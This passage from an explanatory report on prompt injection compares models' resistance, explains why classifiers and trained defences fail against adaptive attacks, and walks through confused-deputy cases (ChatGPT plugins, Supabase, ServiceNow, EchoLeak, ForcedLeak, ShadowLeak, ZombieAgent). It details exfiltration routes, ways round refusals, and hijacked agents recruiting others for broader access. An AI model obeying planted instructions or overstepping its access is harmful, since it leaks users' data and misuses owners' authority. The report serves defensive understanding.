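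With the text at the end of the system prompt, three of the smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, never followed the comment. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 runs under the plain prompt, and o4-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models followed it in all 10. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models' greater ability to follow instructions in a system prompt. If they are right, a better model won't protect a plugin that puts reviews there, because a well-trained model follows text labeled as the developer's.

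Some plugins wrap retrieved text in tags that identify it as data. For text in the user role under the plain prompt, this reduced the attack success rate on OpenAI's models from 28% to 8%. On Gemini models, with the text in the assistant role, the rate rose from 30% to 60%. A format that one provider's models learned in training may be largely unfamiliar to another provider's models.

### How newer models perform

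The most recent of the 11 models came out in 2025, and their providers have since released several generations of successors, which resist prompt injection much better.

Many of the comparable figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a security company. The tests measure whether an agent follows instructions planted in material it processes, and they give the attacker several attempts. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests and, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, drew lessons from a large contest of this kind.

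| Model | Developer | Results published | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | December 2026 | 94.3% |

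Anthropic published the July results in its system card for Opus 5, a safety report released with a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes most of them and adds that a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The December results are Gray Swan's own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* places Anthropic's models close behind the two from Google and mentions no filters around any of the models. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figure for Kimi. The two sets of tests may differ, so the gap between 2.0% and 2.3% isn't meaningful, but the gap between the best models and the two at the bottom of the table matters a lot to anyone choosing a model for a website.

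Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own servers. Open-weight models generally did worse in Gray Swan's tests. A company that hosts one must also supply any filters and monitoring itself.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). It therefore failed against 2.87% of injections planted in text, nearly 300 times its failure rate against a hostile user. GPT-6 Sol belongs to the series before GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Its results are not comparable with Gray Swan's 15-attempt figures, because a different company chose the attacks and counted the successes.

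Results also depend on the agent's task. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that none of Anthropic's attacks on Opus 5 worked in 129 web browsing scenarios. For coding tasks, Anthropic used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and made 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

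None of these tests covers a plugin that pastes customer reviews into the system prompt. The developers' figures are for models in products whose builders generally know which text is untrusted. A shop that uses the same model through a carelessly built plugin may get much less protection.

### Why low rates are not a guarantee

There is a strong argument that training and filters can't fully solve prompt injection, even if they bring the failure rate close to zero. Current models take instructions and data through one channel, so something has to judge which is which. That judgement comes from training on a finite set of examples, so nobody can show that it holds for every text a person could write. Attackers look for the texts that work, and they can try again after each failed attempt.

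Adding a filter doesn't remove the single channel. The usual filter is an injection classifier, a separate and often small language model that reads incoming text and scores how closely it resembles an attack. The application blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent email. Developers train the classifier on harmless text and known attacks, so its score, like the main model's output, is a learned response to the same words. Getting past both models is harder for an attacker but still possible, and the EchoLeak email did get past Microsoft's classifier.

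A classifier may also scan the text too early. In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Adversa used encrypted instructions to get private user data out of xAI's assistant Grok, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). The instructions were unreadable to filters that scan incoming text, because the model decrypted them only after any such scan.

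*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence about attackers who adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen for each. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In one method, a language model proposed many versions of an attack, a program scored each against the defence, and the best versions became the starting point for the next round. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

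Ten of the defences dealt with prompt injection, and the other two with jailbreaking.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
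| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a dummy task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Known attacks from a fixed set succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The defences blocked these familiar attacks, but adaptive tests showed that this protection did not extend to new ones. Most of the successful attacks on StruQ used ordinary text that convincingly imitated system messages, even though StruQ's training was meant to make the model ignore instructions in the data.

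Many of the texts that got past the classifiers presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's task required, and contained nothing obviously hostile. A classifier strict enough to block such text would also block ordinary office messages, which are full of routine steps to complete.

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing resources, and their automated search had access to each classifier's confidence score. Someone who plants a review in an online shop normally gets no such feedback. Human contestants had less information than the automated search but did better. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the contestants between them succeeded in all of them. The contest pooled the efforts of hundreds of people, so it is a better measure of whether an attack exists, which a security guarantee would have to rule out, than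 of how easily one person would find it.

The same gap has since appeared in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is already on sale. In one of its modes, an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's permission. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test it with 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this agent and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. He never told the agent to do anything harmful, so a check for suspicious instructions had little to detect.

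*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. It also claims that no other known benchmark has had any success against that model, which conflicts with the 2.5% attack success rate from Gray Swan. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the long tasks are still a useful addition because they resemble the work companies want agents to do.

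### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the formula would give about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so once the easy ones have been breached, further attempts are mostly against the hard ones.

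An average attack success rate of 1% can therefore describe different systems. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in every scenario, an attacker with 100 attempts usually gets through. If they always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest, repeating an attack doesn't help, but anyone who finds the weak scenario succeeds every time. The results of Kaya and colleagues look more like the second case, since many models followed a given message in all ten runs or in none.

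Spreading the attempts over many targets avoids diminishing returns. An attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 users, with a 0.2% chance of success per email, can expect 20 successes. If the same wording tends to work everywhere or nowhere, the real result may be far more than 20, or none. The attacker can improve the odds by first testing emails on their own account with the same service.

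### The case for relying on imperfect models

The strongest counterargument is that security rarely comes with guarantees and that models are improving quickly, with some of the improvement taking only months. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, blocked all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt there succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

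Two months later, the rate for a single attempt through a graphical interface was 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, a set of notes on that model's system card. In web browsing tests, attackers breached 1 of 148 environments with Mythos Preview, compared with 80.41% with Opus 4.6. When Anthropic's additional safeguards were on, they breached none with Mythos Preview.

Training methods have also changed. Nasr and colleagues criticised defences that learn from a fixed list of attacks. They concluded from earlier work on image recognition that training had given meaningful robustness only when it used attacks optimised during the training itself, and only against the kinds of attack it included. OpenAI has moved in this direction with GPT-Red, a model it announced in July 2026. GPT-Red looks for weaknesses in other models and learned to do so through self-play, in which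 models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes using the model's attacks to make new models more robust. The poor results of StruQ and MetaSecAlign may therefore be a poor guide to how well models trained against an opponent that keeps improving will perform.

According to the same announcement, OpenAI's latest models had already scored too well on the commonly used tests for those tests to reveal further progress. These scores support the claim of improvement, but they also make the remaining weaknesses harder to measure. Attackers have also adapted. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, told reporters in December 2026 that they were using long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

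An application can also limit an attacker's attempts and watch for failed ones. David C recommends logging the model's input, output and tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their methods and a series of failed calls could expose them early. Nasr and colleagues defeated every classifier they tested but still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. These measures work best when the attacker has to practise on the live system, and less well when the attacker has practised elsewhere and needs to send only one email.

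Employees also fall for fraudulent emails, and companies still give them email accounts. A model that fails less often than a tired employee might reduce the total risk. But an employee who becomes suspicious can warn colleagues, whereas thousands of customers may be using copies of the same model with the same weakness. Companies also don't rely on employees' judgement alone. For example, they require a second signature for large payments, and the bank's software enforces that rule even if a fraudster has convinced the first signer.

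David C advises treating prompt injection as a risk that remains after every improvement to the model, and avoiding language models where the system can't tolerate that risk. The kettle shop can probably tolerate a small chance that a reviewer makes the chatbot recommend another brand. The same chance of a reviewer obtaining customers' order details is much less tolerable, and the harm a reviewer can cause depends on what the shop allows the chatbot to do.

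## Whose authority the agent uses

A reviewer on the kettle shop's website has no access to the shop's mail server. But if the reviewer plants an instruction that gets the chatbot to send an email, the server accepts the request because it comes from the shop. The chatbot is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

### The compiler and the billing file

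The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in the system directory that held the statistics file, which also held the company's billing records.

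One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it had, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources but could not specify which one to use when it opened a file. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging notes. The code had been correct when written but became wrong when Tymshare added the permission.

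The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in its directory exposed. Tymshare then added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that identify a file and grant access to it. A customer would hand the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a customer with no access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

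| At Tymshare | In the kettle shop |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model, with the code that runs its tool calls |
| The customer who named the billing file | The reviewer |
| The file name | The instruction in the review |
| Permission to write in the system directory | The shop's database password and mail connection |
| The operating system's permission check | The checks by the database and the mail server |
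| The billing records | Customers' orders |

The source of a request is harder to identify with the chatbot than with the compiler. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so a programmer could at least tell that it came from the customer. A model generates each tool call from its whole context, and the shop's code can't reliably determine whether the customer's question or the review prompted the call. A system that let the model specify whose authority it was using would depend on the model to identify the source correctly.

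### Why a login check doesn't help

A login check establishes who is making a request, and a permission check establishes whether that person is allowed to make it. Suppose a logged-in customer asks whether a kettle is noisy, and a planted review makes the model look up the customer's past orders. The request is made under the customer's login and is for the customer's own orders, so both checks correctly allow it. The shop's records show a customer looking up their orders, and nothing in the request indicates that the customer didn't want this.

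In *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a 2023 post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger compares the problem to cross-site request forgery. In that attack, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser, the confused deputy, send a request somewhere else, such as a command to the visitor's router to change its firewall settings. Websites commonly defend themselves by putting a secret value in their forms and rejecting requests without it. This defence doesn't work for an agent, because the shop's own code sends the tool calls and would attach the secret value to an injected request too.

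An ordinary access-control bug differs from prompt injection, even when it occurs in an AI product. AI Engine, a WordPress plugin with more than 100,000 installations, lets AI agents manage a website through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) describes a flaw in versions 2.8.0 to 2.8.3 that let any logged-in user run the commands meant for those agents. Even a subscriber, the lowest account level on WordPress, could become an administrator.

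This attack required neither prompt injection nor a language model. The plugin checked that the user was logged in, but not that the user was an administrator, until the developer corrected the check in June 2025. The flaw was critical only on sites whose owners had switched on a module that is off by default. The same plugin later had a similar flaw. According to Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026), that version accepted any valid access token without checking that its holder was an administrator. A programmer could find the faulty check in both cases, but an attacker can exploit a confused deputy even when every check works correctly.

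The code that Wordfence published from the corrected version shows that the plugin, working as intended, treats any agent that presents the site's fixed secret token as an administrator, no matter who is giving the agent instructions. If the site's owner asks such an agent to summarise new comments, the agent reads strangers' text with an administrator's permissions.

### Three sources of authority

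How much one planted review can reach depends on where the chatbot's authority comes from.

| Source of authority | In the kettle shop | What one planted review could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user's delegated permissions | The order lookup works under the customer's own login | The orders and address of each logged-in customer whose question retrieves the review |
| A service account shared by all users | The order lookup uses one database password for everyone | Every customer's orders, whoever asks the question |
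| Another agent or plugin | The chatbot can pass problems to a refund agent | Anything the refund agent can do, including paying out money |

A real system can combine these. For example, a refund agent might act under the customer's login or under an account that can refund any order.

### Permissions delegated by the user

An assistant with delegated permissions can do only what its user can do. This limit protects other users but does little to protect the user whose permissions the attacker is using.

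Rehberger demonstrated this in spring 2023 with the plugins OpenAI had just introduced for ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, he showed that text from a web page could make ChatGPT call a second plugin, Expedia's, to search for flights, even though the user had asked only about the page. A flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a more powerful plugin and found Zapier's, which could read a user's email, files and Slack messages once the user had granted access.

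In the next demonstration, the user had enabled Zapier's plugin and WebPilot, a plugin that fetches web pages. The user asked ChatGPT to open a page on which Rehberger had planted instructions. Following them, ChatGPT used Zapier to read the user's latest email, summarised it, and added the summary to a web address on a server that stood in for an attacker's. It then used WebPilot to open the address, which sent the summary to the server. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called this the first working attack he had seen on ChatGPT's plugins that extracted private data.

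The user had given Zapier access to the mailbox, and Zapier's plugin received the request through the user's ChatGPT session. The web page's author had access to neither the mailbox nor the session.

Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm such requests while logged in. Rehberger considered the login essential, because injected text could otherwise have told ChatGPT to open the confirmation link itself. Unlike a login check alone, a confirmation can establish whether the user wants this particular action, but only if the user reads it.

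Users also tend to delegate more than a task requires. Those who used Chat with Code, a plugin for working with code stored on GitHub, to get help with their code also gave ChatGPT the power to make that code public. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes another of Rehberger's demonstrations, in which a malicious page could make the plugin switch all of a user's private repositories to public.

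Office assistants work mainly with permissions delegated by the user. The EchoLeak attack, for example, could expose any data that the targeted employee's Copilot could retrieve. An attacker therefore has a reason to choose a victim with wide access, or to plant text where such a person is likely to come across it.

### One account for everyone

A shared service account is often easier to set up, because the developer creates one password or key and the agent uses it for every request. But the victim's permissions then no longer limit the damage. Direct prompt injection also becomes more dangerous. If the kettle chatbot can look up any order, an attacker can open the chat window and try to make the bot reveal other people's orders, without planting a review or waiting for a victim.

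Supabase, which provides databases for web applications, became the best-known example in 2025. Researchers at General Analysis built a demonstration around a customer support system, which Willison (2025) describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a post by a company that sells access-control software, sets out who could do what:

| Who | Access to the database |
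|---|---|
| Customer | Can create their own support tickets and messages |
| Human support worker | Can read and answer tickets, but cannot open sensitive tables |
| Developer's AI assistant | Can read and change every table |

The database enforced the first two limits through row-level security, rules that set which rows of a table each user may read or change. The developer's assistant in the programming tool Cursor connected with an all-access key called `service_role`, which bypasses those rules.

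In the demonstration, a customer filed a ticket containing an instruction to copy a table of secret access tokens into the ticket as a new message. When the developer later asked the AI assistant to list the latest tickets, it followed the instruction, and the customer could then read the tokens in the ticket. The assistant had far more access than the support worker whose job was to read such messages, and who could not have opened the table even if they had believed the instruction.

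Willison wrote that the key bypasses row-level security. Supabase objected in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its MCP software does not bypass the rules and that the connection was only operating with higher privileges. The two descriptions are compatible, because the database enforced its rules on everyone they covered and the assistant's key was exempt by design. An owner who checked the rules would have found them working correctly, so the key deserves at least as much attention as the rules.

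Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It first objected to the set-up, saying that a professional security team would never connect an agent to a live database in this way. It then accepted that many people who build software with AI work alone and have only the live database. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them, and had tested this even on weaker models, which are more likely to follow such instructions. It had also experimented with classifiers. Both reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

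### Agents that call other agents

An agent that can only read and sort tickets seems harmless. It becomes much more powerful if it can ask another agent for help.

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found this problem in Now Assist, the AI system of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for internal support requests. A Now Assist agent that cannot finish a task alone can find and recruit others. Three default settings made this possible: the available models supported the feature, agents serving the same chat channel automatically became a team, and each new agent was visible to its team. According to Costello, users often didn't realise that their agents were on the same team.

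For the test, Costello gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that could read and categorise tickets and another that could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not open anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do so alone.

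When the administrator used the categorising agent on the ticket, the system called the record-management agent, which opened the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

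The attack used another agent's functions and another user's permissions. The categorising agent couldn't change records, but it recruited an agent that could. AppOmni explains that Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of the person who started the interaction, not the person who wrote the text. The ordinary user therefore gained the administrator's access by getting the administrator's agents to read a ticket.

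If one agent can call a second, and the second can call a third, a successful injection into the first may reach the functions of all three, a risk that checking each agent separately would miss. Adding a powerful agent to a team can therefore make the existing agents dangerous without any change to them, just as Tymshare's new permission made a correct compiler unsafe.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes Costello as calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", not a flaw in the AI. Costello ran the test in a system he had set up himself, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents. The attack works only if the powerful functions run without a person's approval. It needed no unusual access, though, because filing a ticket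 is a basic thing that users of such a system can do.

### How many website chatbots have tools

Supabase and ServiceNow serve developers and large companies, while Kaya and colleagues studied chatbots on small websites. In February 2025, the most widely used plugin in their survey introduced tools, which let chatbots do more than generate text. By April, when the plugin appeared on about 7,600 sites, the researchers had found 144 of its chatbots with at least one active tool.

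| Tool | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| Web search | 43 |
| Tools built by the site | 42 |
| Appointment booking through Calendly | 40 |
| Notifications in Slack | 10 |

The plugin revealed each chatbot's active tools in the chat window's code, so the researchers could count them without risking an accidental booking or message. The tools have very different levels of authority. The Calendly tool, for instance, only gives out links to public calendars.

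The 42 chatbots with site-built tools matter most here. These tools tracked orders, passed conversations to human staff or connected to the owner's private systems. The researchers did not test them because doing so could have affected real businesses, so the survey does not establish whether the order trackers used the customer's login or one shared password. The survey also found that some plugins let a site's developer connect the chatbot to server code, which can potentially do anything the server can do.

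In early 2025, few of these small-business chatbots had enough authority to do serious damage. But that count dates from about two months after the feature launched, and the number with that much authority is probably much higher now.

### Whether LLM scope violation is a new idea

Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak, proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what the attack did. As Ravia (2025) defines it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a scope violation occurs when an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted input was an email from outside the company, and the trusted data was any internal data in Copilot's context.

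Ravia compares this to a program with few privileges that uses a "suid binary" to reach protected resources. On Unix and similar systems, a suid binary is a program that runs with its owner's permissions instead of those of the person who starts it. The command for changing a password traditionally works this way, because it has to edit a file that ordinary users can't. If such a program has a bug, an ordinary user may be able to make it edit something else. In the comparison, the email is the program with few privileges and the model is the suid binary.

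A careless suid program is a standard example of a confused deputy, and Hardy's compiler was in almost the same position. By Aim Labs' own comparison, then, the basic problem is old. Ravia classes the attack as indirect prompt injection and doesn't claim that this general class is new, but he argues that defenders need narrower categories. He points to the buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a region of memory than that region can hold. Programmers gave a separate name to overflows in one region, the stack, and developed a specific defence that places a known value on the stack and stops the program if that value has changed.

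The case for a separate name is strongest when an email's wording doesn't reveal the attack. The EchoLeak email read like instructions to its human recipient. In Ravia's view, the sign of an attack was that an outside email referred to information beyond the email itself. A defence could check for such references in outside emails and rely less on tone or vocabulary.

Prompt injection can differ from Hardy's story in when permission is checked. The compiler had to open the billing file through the operating system, which checked permission at that point, although it checked the compiler's authority instead of the user's. A confidential document may already be in a model's context by the time the model combines it with an outsider's instruction. The search system checked the user's permission when it retrieved the document, and nothing checks it again when the model uses the document.

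The definition is difficult to apply, though, because it depends on the user's consent. Suppose a supplier emails to ask when a delivery is due, and an employee tells the assistant to draft a reply. The outside email has led the model to consult internal records, as the employee wanted. A defence that blocked every lookup prompted by an outside email would make the assistant useless for answering mail. Aim Labs sells protection against scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in establishing the category.

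"LLM scope violation" is best understood as one kind of confused deputy, in which the misused authority is access to data already in the context. The paper *EchoLeak* (2025) paraphrases it more loosely as tricking the AI into violating its trust boundary. That definition would cover nearly every successful prompt injection, so the term would lose most of its value. Aim Labs' narrower definition excludes many harmful actions. For example, an injected instruction can make a chatbot post a phishing link in a company's Slack, as in Kaya and colleagues' experiment, without using any trusted data.

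### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) offers developers and users a simpler test: an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an external channel that could carry the data to an attacker. A single connection can supply all three. For example, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues written by strangers, access private repositories, and publish proposed code changes.

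The plugin, Supabase and ServiceNow cases all fit the pattern.

| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | How the attacker got the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | The user's email | A web page | A request to the attacker's server |
| Supabase | Secret access tokens | A support ticket | A new message in that ticket |
| ServiceNow | A restricted ticket | The attacker's own ticket | Text copied into the attacker's ticket |

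The word "external" can be misleading, because in the Supabase and ServiceNow demonstrations the agent moved data to another part of the same system, where the attacker could read it. Blocking all outgoing connections would not have stopped either attack. Willison notes that making the Supabase connection read-only removes this route, because the assistant can no longer write to the ticket.

The trifecta indicates what an attacker could steal, but the likelihood of theft also depends on how well the model resists injected instructions. The trifecta is a poor guide to attacks that steal nothing. Suppose the kettle shop adds an agent that reads suppliers' emails and orders stock. The agent lacks one part of the trifecta because it has no access to customer records or other secrets, but a supplier's email could still make it buy 5,000 kettles that the shop doesn't need. Another agent might remove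 abusive reviews from the website. It reads only public content, but a planted review could make it delete all the favourable reviews.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledged this gap and welcomed Meta's broader version, the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Under the rule, an agent with all three properties in one session should not work unsupervised.

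Willison soon objected to this too, because Meta's diagram labelled agents with only two of the properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to one can change only unimportant things, as in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

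Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more consistent, but developers must first decide which systems are sensitive. The stock agent clearly has all three properties, because an account that can spend the shop's money is a sensitive system. The review agent is less clear. If the shop decides that its public review page isn't sensitive, the agent satisfies the rule and can delete the favourable reviews without anyone's approval.

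## How a hijacked assistant leaks data or takes action

Some injections only spoil an answer. To get order details out of the kettle shop or spend its money, a reviewer needs the model's output to trigger an action outside the conversation, such as a browser loading an image, a server opening a web page, or the shop's code sending an email. Any route that carries data from the model's context to the attacker is an exfiltration channel.

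What the attacker must control, and what the victim can notice, depends on which software carries out the effect.

| What carries out the effect | What the attacker must control | What the victim can see |
|---|---|---|
| The browser, loading an image | A server from which the browser may load images | The reply, perhaps with a broken image |
| The browser, opening a link | Any website | A link, which leaks nothing until someone clicks it |
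| The AI provider's servers, fetching a page | Any website that the assistant will open | Usually a normal answer |
| A tool, such as email | An address or account the tool can reach, or nothing if the action itself is the aim | A sent message or changed record, if anyone checks |
| A shared record | An account that can read the record | A new or altered record |

### Images from trusted domains

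An application's content security policy (CSP) should stop the browser from loading an image from an attacker's server, but it fails if the attacker can receive data at a domain it allows. EchoLeak bypassed Microsoft's allowlist, and researchers have bypassed two other companies' allowlists in simpler ways.

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read what people submit. PromptArmor put an email with hidden instructions in a test inbox and asked the assistant to summarise recent mail. The assistant's reply contained an image whose address was a link for submitting PromptArmor's form, filled in with the contents of other emails. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and Google stored the contents for PromptArmor to read. As Willison explains in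 *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, this worked because Google Forms accepts submissions through GET, the request type browsers use to load images.

One reply leaked the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. Another leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The user never had to open the attacker's email. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

A domain on the list can also change hands, as happened in ForcedLeak, the Salesforce attack that began with a public enquiry form. According to Noma Security's write-up, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a forum as *ForcedLeak*, the researchers first asked Salesforce's agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered correctly, so they knew it would deal with matters unrelated to sales. They then filled in the form with several questions, some harmless and one about the email addresses of other potential customers. At the end,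 they requested an image whose URL would include those addresses.

Salesforce's content security policy (CSP) would have blocked an image from an unknown server, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the browser sent the customers' addresses to Noma's server.

In Noma's test, the employee told the agent to answer the potential customer's questions and draft an email with the results. This is a natural request, but it comes close to authorising the agent to do whatever the form says, so the test is weaker evidence of what would happen if an employee asked only for a summary.

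Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. These changes closed this route for leaking data but did not stop the agent from following instructions in a form.

### Pages that the provider's servers open

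A CSP doesn't cover pages that the provider's own servers open. Radware exploited this gap in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources to write a report and that users can connect to their Gmail account.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test inbox containing a genuine personnel email, with an employee's name and address, and an attacker's email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. The user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee process. Deep Research read both messages, then sent the employee's details to the researchers' server by including them in a web address it opened. It did not ask for confirmation, and nothing unusual appeared on the screen.

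The first versions of the email failed. The model treated a plain request to send personal data as malicious, and searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. But ChatGPT displayed parts of the model's reasoning, which helped the researchers work out why these versions failed. In the final version, they claimed official authorisation, blamed failed requests on the internet connection, and asked the model to encode the personal details as a security measure. The encoding only changed how the details looked, but Radware thinks OpenAI's lower-level checks then treated them as a harmless string of characters. The final version worked every time in repeated tests.

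The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's network filters and the security software on the employee's computer could not intercept it. The attacker also had more freedom than with an image, because ChatGPT restricted the domains from which it would display images, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the pages that Deep Research could open. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

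OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, so it could no longer add an employee's name to the end. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware got around this rule. The attacker's email supplied a complete address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen text. The rule allowed this because ChatGPT opened each address unchanged. The attacker could then read the text from the server's record of visits.

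The rule failed because the assistant's choice of address can carry information. Choosing one of N addresses can convey up to log₂ N bits, or about 5.2 bits if each of 36 letters and digits has its own address. Even a single address can convey information, because its owner learns whether the assistant opened it. To keep the characters in order, Radware made a separate address for each character in each position, so a block of ten characters required 360 addresses.

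The rule did make leaks much slower. The Superhuman attack took whole emails in one reply, while leaking a long contract letter by letter would take tens of thousands of requests, which OpenAI might notice. But a six-digit login code would take only six requests, so a partial limit on output protects large documents better than it protects passwords and codes.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user has supplied it in the chat. This rule is better because an email's sender can no longer freely choose where the request goes. However, an attacker who got a suitable set of pages into the index might be able to use them in the same way.

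Radware also tried to leak the data through images in the user's browser, but found this less reliable and easier to block.

### Tools that send messages or change records

If an assistant can send email, the attacker needs only an address to receive it. The restrictions on web addresses that Salesforce added after ForcedLeak do not cover email. In 2026 Capsule Security disclosed another prompt injection flaw in the same Salesforce product. Claw Times reports that Salesforce fixed the specific case and now requires a person, by default, to confirm actions that agents take by email. Capsule found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where the instructions came in through a SharePoint form. Microsoft released a patch in January 2026, but Capsule says the patch did not fully stop the leak.

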